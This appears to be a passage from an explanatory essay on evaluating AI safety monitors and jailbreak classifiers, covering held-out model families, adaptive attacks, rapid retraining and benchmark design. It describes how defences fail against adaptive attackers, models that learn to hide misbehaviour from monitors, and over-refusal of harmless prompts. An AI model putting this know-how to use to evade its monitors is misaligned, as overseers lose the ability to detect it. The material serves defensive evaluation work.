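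The test also needs to account for the base model's release date. If a developer builds a monitor on a language model from late 2026, that model may have been trained on output from every family released before then. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* addresses this by reporting separate results for 19 generators released after the model underlying its method. Splitting by date leaves few families to test on, so the uncertainty is large.

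### Retraining on every family

Developers can still train the final monitor on every family, so holding families out for testing doesn't waste their data, which matters most when each new family is expensive to collect. Leave-one-out selection, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz define it, ends by retraining with the chosen settings on all the training domains. After finishing the seven tests, the developer of the sabotage monitor can do the same by choosing the final settings with one more leave-one-out loop over all seven families and then training the monitor on all of them.

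The developer then ships a monitor that was not one of those tested, and has to assume that the same method works about as well when trained on one more family. Extra data will usually help, but a retrained detector can also perform differently because of the random seed alone. Koh and colleagues trained their tumour detector ten times, changing only the seed, and its accuracy on the unfamiliar hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. In *Escalate or Close*, ten training runs of ModernBERT also varied widely on a held-out attack family, and averaging their probabilities gave a result within the range of the individual runs.

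Developers should therefore train several detectors in each round of the test, with different seeds, and report how much the results vary. They also have to set a new threshold for each retrained detector by the same rule and check it on fresh acceptable cases.

Developers can test a shipped monitor directly on each new model family, as long as they score the family's transcripts before adding them to the training data. For jailbreak classifiers, they can practice this on *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which contains ten months of dated harmless and malicious prompts. They would train on the first month, test on the second, add the second month to the training data, and repeat with each later month. One new family isn't enough to confirm the earlier results, but if the monitor scores far below its worst earlier result, developers have good reason to stop relying on it for that family until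 they retrain it.

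## When is a held-out family the wrong test?

A held-out model family is the wrong first test for a developer who will only monitor one model. It also gives little information about attackers who can study the detector, and it may matter less to a developer who can retrain within a day of seeing a new attack. Each of these cases needs a different test, although testing on held-out families can still be partly informative.

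### A monitor for a single model

A company that monitors only its own agents gains little from knowing how the monitor would handle a rival's model. It needs to know how the monitor will handle the next version of its own model, which can differ from the current one as much as a new family does, and the tasks people will give that model. OpenAI evaluates its internal monitoring system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to defeat the system.

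For such a company, the natural split is by version or date, with the newest version taking the place of the held-out family.

This plan is difficult because real incidents are scarce. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) generated transcripts artificially for *StepShield*, a benchmark for monitors of coding agents, partly because they considered genuine rogue events too rare for statistical analysis. If an agent misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, people who read 1,000 random sessions have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding even one case.

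Reviewing the monitor's alerts takes less work. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviews sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. But reviewing alerts only shows how many were justified, because reviewers never see the cases the monitor missed. If all the known incidents came from the monitor's own alerts, its recall on them will be 100% however many others it missed. Even if five incidents were found another way and the monitor caught all five, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall would run from 57% to 100%.

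A developer can collect hundreds of labelled cases from open models in outside families on the same tasks, enough to find a serious weakness in the monitor. The results won't predict recall on the developer's next model. But if the monitor fails on every outside family, it probably depends on habits of the current model, which retraining could change. Prompting the new version to misbehave gives a closer match, provided it follows the instructions and the monitor doesn't just learn to recognise the effects of those instructions.

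The objection doesn't apply to a monitor that a company sells for use on many models. If customers can connect it to Llama, Qwen or a model that doesn't exist yet, they need to know how well it performs on an unfamiliar family.

### Attackers who can study the detector

A held-out attack set is fixed before anyone tries it on the detector. A real attacker may be able to see which attempts fail and adjust the next one. Testers call this an *adaptive* attack.

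Suppose a developer measures recall $R_1, \dots, R_K$ on $K$ held-out attack families. If an attacker can use any of them, and can also invent others, then apart from sampling error

$$R_{\text{attacker}} \le \min_i R_i \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i$$

If average recall is 80% but recall on one family is 35%, an attacker who finds that family faces a recall of at most 35%. The attacker can also try repeatedly. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. A held-out score is therefore at best an optimistic bound on performance against a determined attacker.

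Defences can do much worse against adaptive attacks than against a fixed set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, some of them by people, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), fixed attacks had low success rates against the defences that resisted them best, but those rates rose to as much as 50% when the attacks adapted. A developer who chose a defence by its score on the fixed set could therefore choose badly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that people had misread such scores, mistaking resistance to a known set of attacks for resistance to attackers.

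These studies compare adaptive attacks with fixed benchmarks rather than with held-out families. The attacks in a public benchmark may resemble a defence's training data, so some of the gap could be ordinary overfitting that a held-out test would have exposed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes the two kinds of test and recommends both. Held-out attacks test whether a defence generalises across a stated range of attacks, and adaptive attacks test what happens once attackers respond to the defence.

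Held-out attacks are still worth running first because they take little effort. If a classifier misses 65% of an attack family published a year ago, developers don't need a red team to show that it is weak. Held-out attacks are also a fair test for much ordinary misuse, since many people reuse jailbreaks they found online. *JailbreaksOverTime* explicitly assumes that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't tailor their prompts to it.

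Adaptive tests can measure how much work a successful attack takes, which recall doesn't. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) states that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable, so a count of broken systems would have shown no progress. But it also states that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

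Adaptive tests can also mislead, because they depend on the attacker that the testers choose. The UK institute AISI warned of this in a November 2026 case study, *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*.

A monitored model may itself be the adaptive attacker. Transcripts from a family that isn't trying to avoid detection are a reasonable test of how a monitor will perform on another such family, but a poor guide to how it will perform on a model that has learned to hide its behaviour, for example because its developers trained it against a monitor. Similarly, Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overestimate safety because a real adversary can always be more inventive than the benchmark.

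### Retraining on a few examples

If no detector can anticipate every attack, perhaps developers should concentrate on reacting quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *Rapid Response*. They took six jailbreak strategies, gave each defence a few successful examples, and measured how often new attempts still worked. The best of their five methods used a language model to write up to 1,000 variants of the examples for each strategy, then retrained a safety classifier on them.

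With one example per strategy, this cut the success rate of further attacks by an average of 99.6%. Across the whole test, 12% of attacks still succeeded without the generated variants, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of variants. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

Peng and colleagues also report a 93.6% reduction on "out-of-distribution" attacks, but these were new variants of the same six strategies. The result shows that a classifier can learn a family of attacks from one member, but not how it would handle a seventh family that nobody has noticed yet.

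*JailbreaksOverTime* followed real jailbreaks through 2023. A classifier trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, reduced the average miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This method works because most jailbreaks in the data changed gradually, so last week's classifier could still label most of this week's prompts correctly. It fails when an attack is completely new, because the classifier labels the attack harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

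The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the security company Sangfor updates a small safety classifier in a commercial product. Once staff confirm a new threat, language models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system selects the most useful ones and retrains the classifier. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats by itself. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice.

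Ming and colleagues scored every version of the classifier on six of these threats, which provides a held-out test by date. The table gives the F1 scores.

| New threat | Original version | Last version before training on it | First version after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
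| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Jailbreaks in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training this classifier on earlier threats raised its score on a later one by 3 to 11 points. Training it on the later threat itself then added another 11 to 74 points, so updating the classifier helped more than relying on it to generalise.

The middle column probably understates how well the classifier generalises. Sangfor opened an update only when the deployed classifier had missed something, so the table leaves out any new attack that the classifier already handled well.

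F1 also doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. The original version caught 97% of the role-play jailbreaks but also flagged 67% of the harmless prompts in that test, which a developer who looked only for missed attacks would not have noticed. On gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful requests. After the updates, recall was about 98% on role-play and 99% on gambling, and both false-positive rates were below 2%.

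*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that further training on a new threat can make a classifier worse at older ones, and that retraining from scratch is expensive. It proposes a separate small classifier for each new threat. Sangfor avoids the first problem by retraining from the base model on all the accumulated data, which takes about six hours on eight high-end chips because the model has only 1.7 billion parameters. Retraining this way would be far more expensive for a large language model.

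### Noticing the first cases

Rapid response can't start until somebody notices the attack. Sangfor's process needs at least 30 examples and a person to confirm them. *LiSA* (2026) studies safeguards for AI agents in a harder setting, where failures are sparse, feedback consists of occasional user reports, and repeated retraining is often impractical.

Automatic detection can miss new threats that look ordinary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrains when a prompt looks unlike its training data, and it adapted to new jailbreaks in a median of two update steps. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on territorial and physical-harm misinformation, it never reacted to either, because the text did not look unusual. Its F1 scores stayed at 18.8 for territorial misinformation and 70.1 for physical harm.

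*JailbreaksOverTime* detects attacks by their effect instead of their appearance, by checking whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer requests known to be harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, this check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the continually retrained classifier missed 0.2%. But the check found some new attacks that the classifier had missed, so it is more useful for alerting staff than for blocking prompts.

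A rough calculation shows why performance on unseen attacks still matters. If people make $\lambda$ attempts per day with a new attack, and the detector's recall on it before any update is $r$, the number that get through before the fix is about

$$\lambda\,(1 - r)\,(T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{update}})$$

If an attack is tried 100 times a day and takes ten days to notice and one day to retrain against, a detector that catches none of the attempts lets through 1,100, while one with a recall $r$ of 80% lets through 220. Shortening the update from four days to one would stop only 300 of 1,400 attempts for the first detector, because most of the delay is in noticing the attack. A test on held-out attack families estimates $r$, which fast retraining can't improve in time to protect the first victims.

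Whether 220 is acceptable depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits failures that are individually minor, but may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious damage. To guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic therefore combines classifiers that are hard to bypass with detection of successful jailbreaks and repeated improvements (*Activating ASL3 protections*, 2025). To notice jailbreaks early, it also pays people who report general ones and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

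A developer who relies on rapid response can test the whole process by holding out one attack family and then returning its examples to the training set in stages, for instance 0, 1, 10 and 30. The result with 0 examples measures generalisation, and the later results show how many examples staff would have to find. At each stage, the developer should also retest the other families and the false-positive rate.

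### Unseen failures and secret test sets

Benchmark makers have tried to measure performance on unfamiliar failures in several ways, few of which hold out a model family. In *BELLS*, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) proposed "emerging failure tests", small tests that use recently discovered problems as proxies for undiscovered ones. Independent organisations would keep some of them private, and older ones would gradually become standard tests. Most of this was only a plan, but they did build a set of 200 transcripts of agents playing text adventure games. In half of the transcripts, the agents were instructed to behave unethically.

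*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI systems give unsafe answers to 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then in jailbreak form. Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the original prompts to 18.65% for the jailbreak versions. Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because developers could train on published prompts and raise their scores without making their systems safer.

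Secrecy keeps the exact prompts out of training data, but a developer may still have trained on every attack family in the set, because the attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. To be a true held-out test, the benchmark would need attacks that appeared after each developer had finished collecting data, or a record of what data each developer used.

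The benchmark also has no harmless prompts written as jailbreaks. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues suggest that some may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A safety classifier that flagged all such prompts would score well on this kind of test but frustrate many legitimate users.

Felicia and colleagues hold out incidents in StepShield. They drew up 127 patterns of misbehaviour from real events and security databases, and reserved some for 108 harmful transcripts and 108 matching harmless ones. Nobody used the reserved patterns for training or writing detection rules. This is a sensible test of whether a monitor recognises a new kind of sabotage or data theft, but it doesn't test the monitor on a new model family, because the benchmark relies on GPT-4o and Claude 3 to generate its transcripts.

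The choice of measure can matter as much as the split. One 847-rule detector in StepShield had 86% recall, but over three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Felicia and colleagues therefore also count how many of the detected cases a monitor flags within three steps of the first harmful step. By that measure, the detector did no better than random timing.

A safety classifier's score on a standard benchmark can reveal little about its performance on new threats. Ming and colleagues ran eight released classifiers on six public benchmarks and on Sangfor's six new threats. The ranges of F1 scores for three of the classifiers are below.

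| Classifier | Public benchmarks | New threats | New threats without territorial misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68–96 | 21–93 | 55–93 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75–96 | 11–89 | 78–89 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 53–87 | 1–68 | 29–68 |

The last column matters because developers disagree about what counts as harmful. LlamaGuard's score of 1 on territorial misinformation probably reflects a policy that doesn't cover the subject, which better generalisation wouldn't fix. On the other five jailbreak and harm categories, YuFeng-XGuard did better than LlamaGuard on all five and better than Sangfor's classifier on four, before Sangfor trained on them. So generalisation varies a lot between classifiers, and a buyer who can't retrain one every week has good reason to measure it.

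### Matching the split to the deployment

The right split keeps out of training whatever will be new when the detector is in use.

| Deployment | What will be new | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's monitor for its own model | The next version and its tasks | Hold out the newest version and the latest traffic; add outside families if real incidents are few |
| A monitor sold for use on many models | The customer's model | Hold out each model family in turn, with its good and bad transcripts |
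| A classifier of prompts for a public chatbot | Next month's attacks and harmless requests | Train on earlier months and test on later ones; hold out each attack generator in turn |
| A classifier facing determined attackers | Attacks designed to defeat it | Use held-out attacks as a first filter, then adaptive red-teaming |
| A classifier with rapid updates | An attack with few known examples | Hold out an attack family, then return a few examples at a time |
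| A probe that developers retrain for each model | A new kind of misbehaviour | Hold out each kind of misbehaviour in turn |
| A probe moved to another model without retraining | The model's activations | Hold out the target model's family, and test new kinds of misbehaviour too |
| A verifier | Answers from its own relatives or from other families | Report each family separately, including the verifier's own |
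| A reward model used in training | Replies that the policy learns to write | Score fresh replies from several points in a trial run |
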